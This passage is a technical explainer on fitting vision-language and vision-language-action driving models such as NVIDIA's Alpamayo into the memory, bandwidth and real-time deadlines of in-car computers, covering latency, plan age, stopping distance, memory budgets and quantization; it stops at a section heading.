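# Running vision-language models on a car's own computer within real-time limits

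## What the car's computer runs and how a vision-language model works on it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Carmakers want VLMs because they can describe an unusual road scene in words and work out what to do in it. Researchers have also extended them to output a driving path, and these extended models are called vision-language-action models (VLAs). Both kinds of network have billions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and most first ran on data-centre hardware. In a car, they have to run on the in-vehicle computer, which already has a heavy load from the driving software. This computer consists of one or more chips, with a CPU and a GPU (the processor that does most of the neural-network arithmetic) that usually share one memory.

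### The jobs already on the computer

Conventional driving software is a chain of components. Perception networks find vehicles, people and lanes in camera images and in the 3D points from a lidar, a laser scanner. Tracking links the detections from one frame to the next, prediction estimates where each road user will go, and planning picks a path, which a controller turns into steering and braking. Developers build and tune these parts separately, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field. A toy example in NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Orin Development Platform* (2025), the chip maker's guide to one of its vehicle computers, has a camera detector and a lidar detector that both feed a piece of brake logic. The car's computer also runs cabin functions, and NVIDIA lists conversational assistants and driver and occupant monitoring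 among the uses of its in-car language-model software.

The jobs run at different rates. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an August 2026 fact sheet on its Alpamayo driving models, the seven cameras used to record its public driving dataset capture 30 frames a second, while the first Alpamayo models take in 10. Lidars commonly complete 10 to 20 sweeps a second, and perception and tracking keep pace with the sensors. A planner typically issues a new path about 10 times a second, and the controller corrects steering and speed several times between paths. Driver monitoring runs at the rate of its own camera, but it looks for inattention that lasts seconds. A cabin assistant has no fixed rate and runs when somebody speaks.

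### What a VLM adds, and the three places to put it

The chain handles ordinary traffic well. According to Hu and colleagues, however, the hand-written rules and interfaces between its parts break down in rare situations, and early perception errors grow as they pass down the chain. Networks that map images straight to actions remove the interfaces, but they are hard to inspect and also do poorly on scenes that are rare in their training data. A VLM has general knowledge from its earlier training on images and text, and it can write out its reasoning before it acts.

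How much that helps is measurable. For NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), researchers trained a small VLA (half a billion weights) with and without written reasoning and compared the results by minADE, the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest of the model's predicted paths. Over six seconds on a set of hard scenes, reasoning cut the error from 0.994 to 0.868 m. On ordinary scenes the gain was smaller, from 0.834 to 0.794 m. The team then let the models drive in a simulator through 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The share of runs in which the car left the drivable area fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, with margins of error of three and two percentage points, so that difference may be chance. (NVIDIA's later fact sheet attaches the resulting "35% reduction" to close encounters. In the paper it belongs to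 the off-road rate.)

A VLM can fill three roles in a car:

- **Driving planner.** One model goes from camera images to a path, and the car waits for it at every step. Hu and colleagues call this the end-to-end design.
- **Slower adviser.** The VLM writes guidance, such as "yield" or "change lanes", and a fast conventional planner turns it into a path and enforces physical limits. This is the survey's "dual-system" design. DriveVLM, an early example, leaves the trajectory to a classical planner. The newest large Alpamayo model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can output such high-level manoeuvres for this purpose.
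- **Cabin assistant.** The model answers passengers' questions, including questions about why the car did what it did.

The effect of a delay depends heavily on what the model is used for. If it plans the car's path, a late answer leaves the car following an old one. If it advises a separate, faster planner, late advice is stale, but the fast planner is still driving. If it answers people in the cabin, a delay is only an annoyance.

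### Why the driving loop stays in the car

A data centre can run the largest models, and a car could in principle send it pictures and wait for a plan. At a motorway speed of 30 metres a second, the car travels 3 metres for every tenth of a second it waits.

A car can't depend on a remote model mainly because mobile connections are unreliable. Tunnels, dead spots and crowded cells disrupt them, and no mobile network can guarantee that every reply will arrive within a fixed fraction of a second. The car would still need a complete driving system on board for when a reply didn't come, so the remote model would only be an optional source of advice. Data volume is a smaller obstacle. NVIDIA's public dataset, which includes lidar and full-resolution video, holds 133 terabytes for 1,700 hours of driving. That is about 170 megabits a second per car, too much to count on from a mobile connection,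 but a car could send small compressed images instead.

NVIDIA describes perception, sensor fusion and real-time decisions in modern vehicles as "all processed entirely onboard". Training, labelling recordings and teaching smaller models have no deadline, so they stay in the data centre. As of August 2026, NVIDIA classed its published Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in the cloud. Developers distil them into a student, a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one, for use in the vehicle. NVIDIA's November 2026 post on Alpamayo 2 Edge, *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits*, also treats larger models as the foundation for ones that fit on board.

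### One camera frame on its way to a trajectory

The first Alpamayo models are a good example because NVIDIA has published how they work. The model in the *Alpamayo-R1* paper is now called Alpamayo 1, and its successor is Alpamayo 1.5. Each released version has about 10 billion weights, with 8 billion in the backbone, which does the reading and reasoning, and 2 billion in the action head, which produces the trajectory. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to speed these models up, divides the work into four stages: encode, prefill, decode and action.

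**Encode.** A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1*, a 448-by-280-pixel image becomes a 32-by-20 grid of patches. The encoder then halves the grid in each direction to 16 by 10, which gives 160 tokens. Alpamayo 1.5 typically takes the last four frames from each of four cameras. At 160 tokens each, those 16 images come to 2,560 tokens. Self-driving cars often carry six to ten cameras, and with this kind of encoder the token count grows in proportion to the number of cameras.

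**Prefill.** The backbone processes all the image tokens in one pass, together with the car's recent motion and any text, such as a navigation instruction. Every layer computes intermediate results for each token, and the software stores them in the KV cache so that it can reuse them when processing later tokens.

**Decode.** The backbone now writes its reasoning, normally one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. Li and colleagues put the average for Alpamayo 1.5 at about 16 tokens, enough to state that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. The text is short because annotators tied each explanation in the training data to one driving decision and recorded only the causes relevant to it.

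**Action.** The action head takes the contents of the KV cache and, starting from random noise, refines a trajectory over several passes, a technique called flow matching. NVIDIA's researchers used five passes in their timing tests; Li and colleagues used eight. The output is 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ* for each tenth of a second. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions. With Δt = 0.1 s, speed *v* and heading *θ*, each step is:

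- v(next) = v + a·Δt
- θ(next) = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²
- x(next) = x + ½·Δt·[v·cos θ + v(next)·cos θ(next)], and the same for y with sines

A car going straight at 10 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² slows to 9.8 m/s in the first step and moves 0.99 m. Sixty-four steps make a path covering the next 6.4 seconds. Because these equations generate every path, the head cannot produce one in which the car jumps sideways.

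Hu and colleagues distinguish four types of action head: those that write the action as text or special tokens, those that compute the numbers directly, those that choose among candidate paths, and those that generate a path from noise, as Alpamayo's does. The choice affects comfort as well as speed. When NVIDIA's team compared a token-writing version with the flow-matching one, 44% of the token-writing version's paths stayed within a comfortable range of acceleration, against 97% of the flow-matching version's.

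### Arithmetic limits prefill, memory bandwidth limits decode

Prefill and decode use the same backbone and weights, but Li and colleagues describe prefill as compute-bound and decode as memory-bound. This is because a GPU cannot hold billions of weights next to its arithmetic units. It has to fetch them from main memory on every pass, at a rate set by memory bandwidth, which is measured in gigabytes per second.

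For each weight it fetches from memory, the GPU does about one multiplication and one addition per token in the pass. Prefill processes thousands of tokens together, so the GPU does thousands of operations with each weight it fetches. Ordinary decoding processes one token at a time, so the GPU fetches the whole backbone again for every token and does only about two operations with each weight.

NVIDIA's DRIVE Thor vehicle chip shows how lopsided this is. Its peak is 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and its memory delivers 273 gigabytes a second, so it can perform about 3,700 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Suppose each weight occupies one byte. Prefill over 2,560 tokens then needs 5,120 operations per byte fetched, and arithmetic is the bottleneck. Decode needs two, and the arithmetic units spend more than 99.9% of the time waiting. (The crossover is at about 1,800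 tokens. Real software falls short of peak arithmetic, which would bring the crossover lower.)

The same figures give a minimum decoding time. Eight billion one-byte weights are 8 gigabytes, which take 29 milliseconds to fetch at 273 gigabytes a second. The chip must fetch them again for each token, so sixteen tokens take nearly half a second, even if nothing else in the car is using the memory. A chip with more computing power but the same memory bandwidth would decode no faster. Decoding is faster if the chip fetches fewer bytes or produces more than one token per fetch.

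### The chips, and the ones that only look similar

Makers advertise vehicle chips in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), which matters for prefill. Bandwidth, listed in the table below, matters more for decode. The figures for the two DRIVE computers come from the Orin guide and the December 2025 Thor specification (NVIDIA, 2025). The Jetson module figures come from *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025), and the workstation card figures come from an NVIDIA datasheet.

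| Hardware | Meant for | Memory | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE AGX Orin | Cars | 32 GB | up to 200 GB/s | 200 W (whole developer kit) |
| DRIVE AGX Thor | Cars | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 350 W (whole developer kit) |
| Jetson T5000 (Thor) | Robots | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W (module) |
| Jetson T4000 (Thor), preliminary | Robots | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–70 W (module) |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q | Workstations | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | up to 300 W (card) |

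From Orin to Thor, peak 8-bit arithmetic rose about fourfold, from 254 to 1,000 TOPS, while bandwidth rose by about a third. A model moved from Orin to Thor should therefore speed up far more in prefill than in decode, unless Thor's support for 4-bit numbers also allows smaller weights. The power figures for the DRIVE kits cover a complete development computer, so they are a poor guide to what the chip alone draws. Some cars will carry more than one chip. Hyperion, the reference design that NVIDIA sells for vehicles from driver assistance up to robotaxis, has two DRIVE Thors. The second chip is there partly for redundancy, so a single model may not be able to use both.

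Several Chinese carmakers now design their own chips. Liu (2026), in *Smart-driving chips*, reports 1,280 TOPS for Li Auto's Mach M100 and more than 2,100 for three of BYD's Xuanji A3 chips working together. Nio has introduced the NX9031, and Xpeng is developing a chip called Turing. The TOPS figures are the companies' own, and without memory bandwidth figures they don't show how fast any of these chips would decode.

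The name Thor is confusing because two different computers share it. DRIVE Thor and Jetson Thor have the same GPU generation, CPU design and memory bandwidth, so a timing on Jetson Thor is the closest common substitute for one on a car's computer. But the two run different system software, and the larger Jetson module has twice the memory of the DRIVE kit, so a model that runs comfortably on it may not fit in the car.

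Desktop and workstation cards differ much more from a car's computer. In tests by Li and colleagues, the unmodified Alpamayo 1.5 took 0.72 seconds to produce one trajectory on an RTX PRO 6000 and 3.77 seconds on Jetson Thor. The difference is a factor of about five, close to the gap in bandwidth. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 milliseconds for its model, a figure often repeated in connection with the paper's road tests, but this was also measured on a workstation card, the RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell. For robotics, *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tabulates six well-known VLA configurations, and every timing comes from a desktop card, a data-centre GPU or a cloud cluster rather than an embedded chip.

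## Setting the deadline for each task

Alpamayo 1.5 takes 0.72 seconds to produce a plan on a workstation graphics card. Whether that is too slow depends on how fast the car is going, how far ahead its sensors reach and what the rest of the software does while the model runs. An engineer can calculate a deadline from these, though much of the research on driving models assumes a round figure of 100 milliseconds.

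### Latency, output interval and plan age

A planner's *latency* is the time from when the camera captures the newest frame the plan uses to when the controller receives the plan. The *output interval* is the time between consecutive plans. *Plan age* is how old the plan's newest frame is when the controller acts on the plan.

If a model has latency L and delivers a plan every T seconds, each plan is L seconds old when it arrives and L + T seconds old when the next one replaces it. The plan the car is following is therefore L + T/2 seconds old on average. A model that starts on a new frame as soon as it finishes the last has T = L, so the average age is 1.5 times the latency. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive nearly the same figure in *VLALagBench*, a benchmark for robot arms.

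Measurements on a real vehicle fit this arithmetic. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran public driving models on a workstation GPU installed in a full-size electric van. One model, DriveVA, had a latency of 1.50 s and delivered a plan every 1.5 s, which should give an average plan age of 2.25 s. The measured median was 2.26 s. The neural network took only 1.03 s of the latency. Preparing images and passing data between programs took most of the rest, so a deadline has to cover the whole path from camera to controller.

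The worst-case delay matters more than the average delay. Suppose a load falls from a lorry just after the camera has captured the frame that the model is about to process. Up to one interval (the time between the starts of successive runs) passes before the model takes in a new frame, and the model then needs its full latency, L, to produce a plan that reflects the fallen load. If each run starts as soon as the last one ends, the interval is also L, so the delay can reach 2L.

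A model taking 717 ms can therefore respond up to 1.43 s late, by which time a car at 30 m/s has travelled 43 m. At 175 ms, the delay is up to 0.35 s and the distance 10.5 m. That is a little slower than the 151 ms Li and colleagues reached by speeding up Alpamayo 1.5. The unmodified Alpamayo 1.5 took 3.77 s on Jetson Thor, so the delay could reach 7.5 s. The path it plans covers only 6.4 s, so in that case the car would reach the end of its path before the next one arrived.

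### From delay to stopping distance

A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs v²/2a metres to stop, and it covers another *v* metres for every second before the brakes act. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, use this formula, with *t* here standing for the total delay:

d = v²/2a + v·t

In the worst case, *t* is L + T plus any delay that the model's own timing leaves out. This example assumes that the camera needs 0.1 s to expose and deliver an image and the brakes need 0.15 s to build up force. An engineer would measure both on the actual car. The example uses a braking rate of 4.9 m/s², half the acceleration of gravity. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for calculating tolerable delay, uses this rate as its minimum for hard braking.

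From 30 m/s, braking alone takes 92 m. Delays in the camera and brakes add another 7.5 m. In total, the car stops in 142 m with a model that takes 717 ms to run, and in 110 m with one that takes 175 ms.

Turning the formula round gives the deadline. If the car can reliably see an obstacle at distance D, and the camera and brakes together take t₀, a model running back to back must satisfy:

L ≤ ½ · [(D − v²/2a)/v − t₀]

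With D = 120 m, the limit is about 340 ms. With D = 100 m, it is 11 ms, which no VLM of this size could meet. If the car slows to 25 m/s, the limit at D = 100 m rises to 600 ms. A deadline is meaningful only for a given top speed and sensing range, and lowering the speed can add more time than software optimisation could save.

Other traffic makes D change from moment to moment. In *COLA*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) delayed a car's control commands by increasing amounts until it crashed. When following another vehicle with a 10 m gap, the car could tolerate a delay of 622 ms at 20 km/h and 411 ms at 35 km/h. At only 25 km/h, the limit was 236 ms when a vehicle cut in 4.7 m ahead, and 160 ms when one came out from behind an obstruction and cut in 3.9 m ahead.

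Hsiao and colleagues calculate the limit continuously. For each nearby road user, their software searches for the longest delay that would still let the car brake in time. It then sets each camera's frame rate according to the most urgent road user in view. In their simulated scenarios, the car stayed safe while processing at most 36% of the frames required at a fixed 30 frames per second. Their model also allows for a detector that needs five frames to confirm an object. Such a detector needs a short interval between outputs because it has to wait for several frames in turn.

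### Pipelining gives more plans, not fresher ones

In a pipeline, one processor starts on the next frame while another finishes the current one. The slowest stage sets the time between outputs, but each frame must pass through every stage, so its latency is the sum of all the stage times.

In *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) split Orion, a driving VLA, between a data-centre GPU and a server CPU. On the GPU alone, the latency and the interval between plans were both 520 ms. With the split, the interval fell to 404 ms, but the latency rose to 760 ms because the CPU was slower. Plans came 29% more often, but each was 240 ms older on arrival. The worst-case response time, which is the interval plus the latency, rose from 1.04 s to 1.16 s, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3.7 m further in that extra time.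 The paper's headline "average latency" of 408 ms is an interval between outputs.

A better-balanced pipeline can help a little. If two equally fast processors each did half of Orion's work, the interval would be 260 ms and the worst-case response 0.78 s. The gain would come entirely from a shorter wait for the next frame, because each plan would still be 520 ms old when it arrived.

The van is a more extreme case. LTF, a small conventional driving network, produced a plan every 0.09 s, but the median plan age was 0.80 s. Inference took only 0.06 s. The delay came mostly from the cameras, since the last of the three images took 0.63 s to reach the computer. The system's output rate meets a 10 Hz target, but its latency is about eight times a 100 ms target.

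### Where the 100 ms target comes from

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed an early and often repeated deadline in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*. They acknowledged that the performance requirement was "still largely undefined" and based theirs on human reaction times. A human driver's fastest action takes 100 to 150 ms, and they argued that a car should react faster than that, so it should process a scene within 100 ms and do so at least ten times a second. They added that this agreed with figures from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Udacity, which had built a self-driving car.

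Running ten times a second also suits the hardware. Lidars often run at 10 Hz, and according to Liu and colleagues, Baidu's Apollo driving software combines its sensor data at that rate, partly because its planner takes around 100 ms and could not keep up with the cameras. Radio messages between vehicles have a separate 100 ms convention, which *Safe Human-Inspired Mesoscopic Hybrid Automaton for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) gives as the usual maximum for road safety. Later work often treats the number as settled. For example, in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) state without a calculation that vehicles must react within roughly 100 ms to avoid collisions.

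The human comparison is weaker than it looks, because 100 ms is the fastest a person can react, and drivers normally take much longer. In the driver studies that Lin and colleagues cite, drivers react in 600 ms when they expect an interruption and 850 ms when they don't. A typical driver needs 0.96 s to release the accelerator, 1.64 s to begin steering around an accident and 2.2 s to reach maximum braking. With the allowances used above, the 717 ms model would apply the brakes within 1.7 s even in the worst case, and the 175 ms model within 0.6 s. By this standard, both are competitive with people. However, a human driver who sees children by the road may slow down before anything happens, which reaction times don't measure.

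Direct evidence for 100 ms comes from Weng and Yun, who added delay to a small network driving in the CARLA simulator. With delays of up to 100 ms, the network completed at least 92% of its runs. At 150 ms collisions jumped, and at 200 ms it completed at most 8% of runs and collided in at least 83%. The network issued steering and pedal commands directly, and the car held each command until the next. In the runs from 100 ms upwards, the researchers also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay. The results therefore apply to direct control with held commands and do not show what happens when a controller follows a path.

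The tolerable delay varies with the task, even at the same speed. In tests by Wen and colleagues, a delay of 100 ms cut a robot arm's success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task with a slowly moving target, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Old images reduced success most on tasks that needed precise placement.

### When slower replanning works

If a VLA outputs several seconds of path, the car can follow that path while the model computes the next one. The controller steers the car back onto the path whenever it drifts. An old path is still usable as long as a new one would be much the same.

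Huang and colleagues call this "plan tracking" and contrast it with "command hold", in which the car repeats its last steering and acceleration command. Under command hold, an acceleration error of Δa puts the car ½·Δa·t² out of position after t seconds. An error of 1 m/s² puts it half a metre off after one second and two metres off after two. In simulation, they tested command hold with SimLingo, a VLA that needs about 600 ms per plan. They set a 500 ms deadline and repeated the last command whenever SimLingo missed it. The car collided on 80 to 90% of routes.

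On the van, they tested plan tracking by deliberately holding back LTF's finished plans:

| Median plan age | Trips completed | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 s | 5 of 5 | Normal |
| 1.59 s | 3 of 3 | Smooth |
| 2.34 s | 3 of 3 | Jerky steering |
| 3.88 s | 0 of 2 | Left the lane |

Each plan covered 4 s. At the longest delay, the controller followed an expired plan 44% of the time. The team had set a 1.2 s deadline in advance, which turned out to be cautious for LTF on this route.

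The van trial is good evidence that a 100 ms deadline is unnecessary for following a quiet road at low speed, but not for much more. The route was 143 m long with one right turn. The van drove at no more than 4 m/s, so a plan 2.34 s old was at most about 9 m out of date. At 30 m/s, a car covers that distance in 0.31 s. The researchers also did not stage any sudden hazards, and an old plan is most dangerous when the scene has changed since the model last processed an image.

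*AsyncShield* (2026), a study of robots guided by a remote VLA, reports an example of that failure. Under poor network conditions, one method joined successive plans smoothly and followed them more closely than any other, with an average error of 0.67 m. It finished only 40% of its tasks because it was following old plans towards moving obstacles. Accurate tracking of an old plan is likewise no help on the road when another car cuts in, a parked car hides a pedestrian, or the traffic ahead brakes suddenly.

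Slow replanning therefore needs a faster component beside it that can detect a new hazard and override the plan. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) describes a navigation system in which a local planner keeps proposing paths and never waits for the VLM. The VLM's late answers only influence the choice among current paths. The local planner then has the tight deadline, and the VLM can have a looser one.

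### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Real-time engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Missing a hard deadline even once counts as a system failure. A result that misses a firm deadline is worthless and the software drops it, but the system can tolerate an occasional miss. A result that misses a soft deadline is still useful, but less so.

Planning usually has a firm deadline, stricter than the soft deadline of a cabin assistant but less strict than the hard deadline of steering control. When a plan is dropped, the car follows the previous one for another interval, which is harmless on an empty road, but after several drops in a row it reaches the end of its planned path. A planner's deadline therefore needs a limit on consecutive misses as well as on how often misses happen.

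Average latency doesn't show how slow the worst runs are or when they occur. In tests of Apollo by Liu and colleagues, the unmodified software had an average latency of 74 ms, within a 100 ms target, but a worst case of 203 ms, about twice the target. Latency also rose with the number of vehicles within 25 m, so slow runs were more likely in dense traffic, where a late plan is more dangerous.

Percentiles are better, but they have to be high. A planner running 10 times a second produces 36,000 plans an hour. If it meets its deadline 95% of the time, 1,800 plans are late. At 99%, 360 are late, and at 99.99%, fewer than four. Lin and colleagues recommend using the 99.99th percentile or the worst case. Huang and colleagues used the 95th percentile to decide which models to try with a safety driver at the wheel, which is a much less demanding purpose.

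A worst-case bound that covers every conceivable delay may be many times longer than any delay that occurs in practice. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls fixed worst cases overly pessimistic and averages unsafe, and recommends stating timing requirements as probabilities. It also recommends limiting the total delay from sensor to actuator, which can be too long even when every component meets its own deadline. A usable requirement might read, "in dense city traffic, plan age exceeds 400 ms in at most 1 in 10,000 control steps, and never for more than half a second at a time."

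The table below gives an example of such requirements for one car. **All values are illustrative** and come from no standard or product. The VLA's deadline is the one calculated above for 30 m/s and a sensing range of 120 m. That calculation left no slack, so any time the VLA misses this deadline, the car has to switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers have checked in advance.

| Task | Rate | Deadline | Type | Tolerated misses |
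|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed control | 100 Hz | 10 ms | Hard | None |
| Emergency-braking check | 20 Hz | 100 ms | Hard | None |
| Detection and tracking | 10 Hz | 100 ms | Firm | 1 in 10,000, never two in a row |
| Conventional planner | 10 Hz | 100 ms | Firm | 1 in 10,000, never three in a row |
| VLA planning the path | 3 Hz | 340 ms, model only | Firm | 1 in 10,000, each with a fallback |
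| VLM advising a fast planner | 1 Hz | 1 s | Firm | 1 in 100 |
| Driver monitoring | 10 Hz | 500 ms | Firm | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cabin assistant | On request | 1 s to first words | Soft | 1 in 20 |

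## Fitting the models into memory

A model can meet its deadline only if its weights are already in memory when the camera frame arrives. On DRIVE Thor, the operating system, the conventional driving software, the camera buffers and every VLM or VLA in the car must share 64 GB of memory. Model size also affects decoding speed, so a model that fits easily can still be too slow.

### What takes up the memory

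The weights usually need the most space. Their size is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. Roh, Kim and Kim (2026), in *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked this out for Alpamayo 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that takes two bytes per weight:

| Part | Weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 0.58 billion | 1.15 GB |
| Backbone layers | 7.58 billion | 15.17 GB |
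| Output layer (picks the next token) | 0.64 billion | 1.28 GB |
| Action head | 2.28 billion | 4.56 GB |
| KV cache, working space and software buffers | – | about 1.5 GB |
| Total | 11.1 billion | about 23.7 GB |

The KV cache is small here, but it grows with every added camera, frame and simultaneous request. For each token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in several parallel sets called KV heads. The size in bytes is:

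KV cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

Alpamayo 1's backbone has 36 layers and 8 KV heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes per number, each token takes 147 kilobytes in the KV cache, and an input of 3,000 tokens takes 0.44 GB. To save memory, the model's 32 query heads (the parts that look up earlier tokens) share the 8 KV heads. With 32 KV heads, the cache would take 1.8 GB.

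Working space is harder to predict because it depends on the software. Some programs record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it for each frame, which saves time, but each recording reserves its own memory. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, timed seven robot VLAs. For two of these models, four such recordings for batches of eight requests took 11 to 13 GB on top of 13 to 14 GB of weights. Generating several candidate trajectories also takes memory. According to Li and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 needs about 31.6 GB in 16-bit form to produce six trajectories, about 9 GB more than the weights of a model this size.

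A model that loads may still run out of memory later, so engineers should measure peak memory over a long run. In *EdgeVLN* (2026), the 8-bit version of a robot-navigation model loaded on a Jetson Orin NX module with 16 GB but ran out of memory after eight steps. Sometimes memory use peaks during loading. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) leaves out the smallest Orin module because it kept running out of memory, and attributes this to the extra space needed to convert weights to fewer bits on the device. Developers can do the conversion on a data-centre GPU instead, as NVIDIA recommends for its vehicle software.

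The rest of the driving software also needs memory. Autoware, an open-source driving system, took 7.8 GB of GPU memory in a test vehicle used by Hu and colleagues. On a chip where the CPU and GPU share one memory, the operating system and all the CPU programs use it too. If they need another 8 GB (an assumption for this example), about 48 GB remains on DRIVE Thor and 16 GB on DRIVE Orin. Alpamayo 1 in BF16 would fit on Thor but not on Orin.

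### Memory bandwidth caps decoding speed

When the chip handles one request at a time (batch size one), it has to read the backbone, the output layer and the KV cache once for every token. This gives an upper limit on decoding speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Good software can generate tokens almost as fast as memory bandwidth allows. Waseem and Hassan measured a bandwidth of 253 GB/s on a Jetson Thor, a little below the specified 273 GB/s. At that rate, reading the roughly 13 GB of BF16 weights in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 51 ms. Their fastest version took 52 ms per token, or 19 tokens a second.

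NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* give figures for smaller weights, measured on a Jetson Thor developer kit running TensorRT Edge-LLM. NVIDIA's *Accelerating LLM and VLM Inference for Automotive and Robotics* presents this software as being for both DRIVE Thor and Jetson Thor. The models in this table use NVFP4, which takes about 4.5 bits per weight. The limits are calculated from each model's nominal size and a bandwidth of 273 GB/s, ignoring the KV cache.

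| Model | Weights read per token | Limit (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.34 GB | 809 | 318.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 GB | 121 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (a VLM) | 3.9 GB | 69 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 GB | 61 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (a VLM) | 15.2 GB | 18 | 10.5 |

The 7B and 8B models reach 83% and 90% of the limit. The smallest model reaches 39%, probably because fixed overhead, such as launching each GPU operation, takes up a larger share of its 3 ms per token. In a car, cameras, perception networks and CPU programs also use the memory, so less bandwidth would be left for decoding than in a benchmark.

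The limit on decoding speed depends on how many weights the chip reads for each token, which can be far fewer than it stores. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for any one token. In 4-bit form it took 15.9 GB and decoded 81.3 tokens a second. Qwen3.5-27B, which uses all its weights, took 15.0 GB and decoded 10.5 tokens a second. Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni also uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights but decoded 24.5 tokens a second, so the design doesn't guarantee as large a gain.

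Memory bandwidth also limits action heads. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a timing study of robot VLAs, found it to be the bottleneck for generating actions on a Jetson. Alpamayo 1's action head takes up 4.56 GB in BF16, and each refinement pass reads all of it. At 273 GB/s, that takes at least 17 ms per pass, or 84 ms for five passes and 134 ms for eight. Quantizing only the backbone does not reduce this time.

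### Five separate models, or one that serves every task

Suppose a carmaker runs a separate 7B model for each of five tasks: planning the path, advising a conventional planner, describing hazards, monitoring the driver and answering passengers. The weights alone take up 70 GB in BF16, which is more than DRIVE Thor's memory. In NVFP4 they take up about 20 GB, so all five models could fit.

The five models would still be slow. If each task needs 20 output tokens, generating all 100 in sequence at 57.7 tokens a second takes 1.7 s, and a car at 30 m/s travels 52 m in that time. In NVIDIA's test, encoding a small image and processing the prompt took another 77 ms per request, which brings the total for five requests to 2.1 s. That test used only 376 input tokens, while the images from Alpamayo 1.5's cameras take well over 2,500.

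Running the five models at the same time would not solve the problem. Each token still requires a pass over its model's weights, so the chip has to move about 390 GB in total. This takes at least 1.4 s at full bandwidth, regardless of how the software interleaves the work.

With one shared model, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for several requests. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B generated 54.9 tokens a second for a single request and 308.7 in total for eight simultaneous requests. Each decoding pass for the eight requests took 26 ms instead of 18 ms but produced eight tokens instead of one. NVIDIA gives no result for five requests, but decoding five 20-token answers together should take between the times for one and eight, or 0.36 to 0.52 s.

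Batching doesn't speed up prefill, which tends to be limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. Reading one prompt took 31 ms, and reading eight together took 388 ms. Including prefill, eight answers of 20 tokens would take about 0.9 s as a batch and 3.2 s one after another. But an urgent request would finish in 0.4 s on its own, so batching it with seven others would more than double its wait. Batching also requires the tasks to use the same weights. Adapters, which are small sets of weights added for each task, are meant to allow this.

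### What the number formats change

Quantization reduces the bits used to store weights, and sometimes also the bits used in calculations. Engineers describe the combination with two numbers. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the intermediate values that pass through the network. NVIDIA's vehicle software handles the main formats as follows:

| Format | Bytes per weight | Matrix multiplications | DRIVE chips |
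|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2 | 16-bit | Orin, Thor |
| FP8 | 1 | 8-bit | Thor |
| INT4 | about 0.5 | 16-bit | Orin, Thor |
| NVFP4 | about 0.56 | 4-bit | Thor |

FP8 is a floating-point format, so its values lie close together near zero and further apart at the extremes. INT4 has 16 evenly spaced values, which the software multiplies by a scale shared by a group of weights. NVIDIA's INT4 models use AWQ, a method that uses typical activations to identify which weights most need protection from rounding.

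NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as having an 8-bit scale for each block of 16 numbers and one 32-bit scale for each whole table of weights. The block scales add half a bit per weight, so NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per weight instead of 4. Before scaling, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.02, and the three largest available values are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12. A weight of 0.10 is then off by 20% whether it rounds up or down. Small blocks help because one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for only 15 others.

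Memory savings are smaller than expected from the bit counts because some parts stay in 16 bits. NVIDIA's software keeps the KV cache, attention and output layer in FP16. Li and colleagues built a 4-bit version of Alpamayo 1.5 that also has a 16-bit action head. It uses 18.3 GB of memory instead of 31.6 GB, a little over half the saving expected from storing the whole model in 4 bits.

### Why INT4 and NVFP4 differ in prefill

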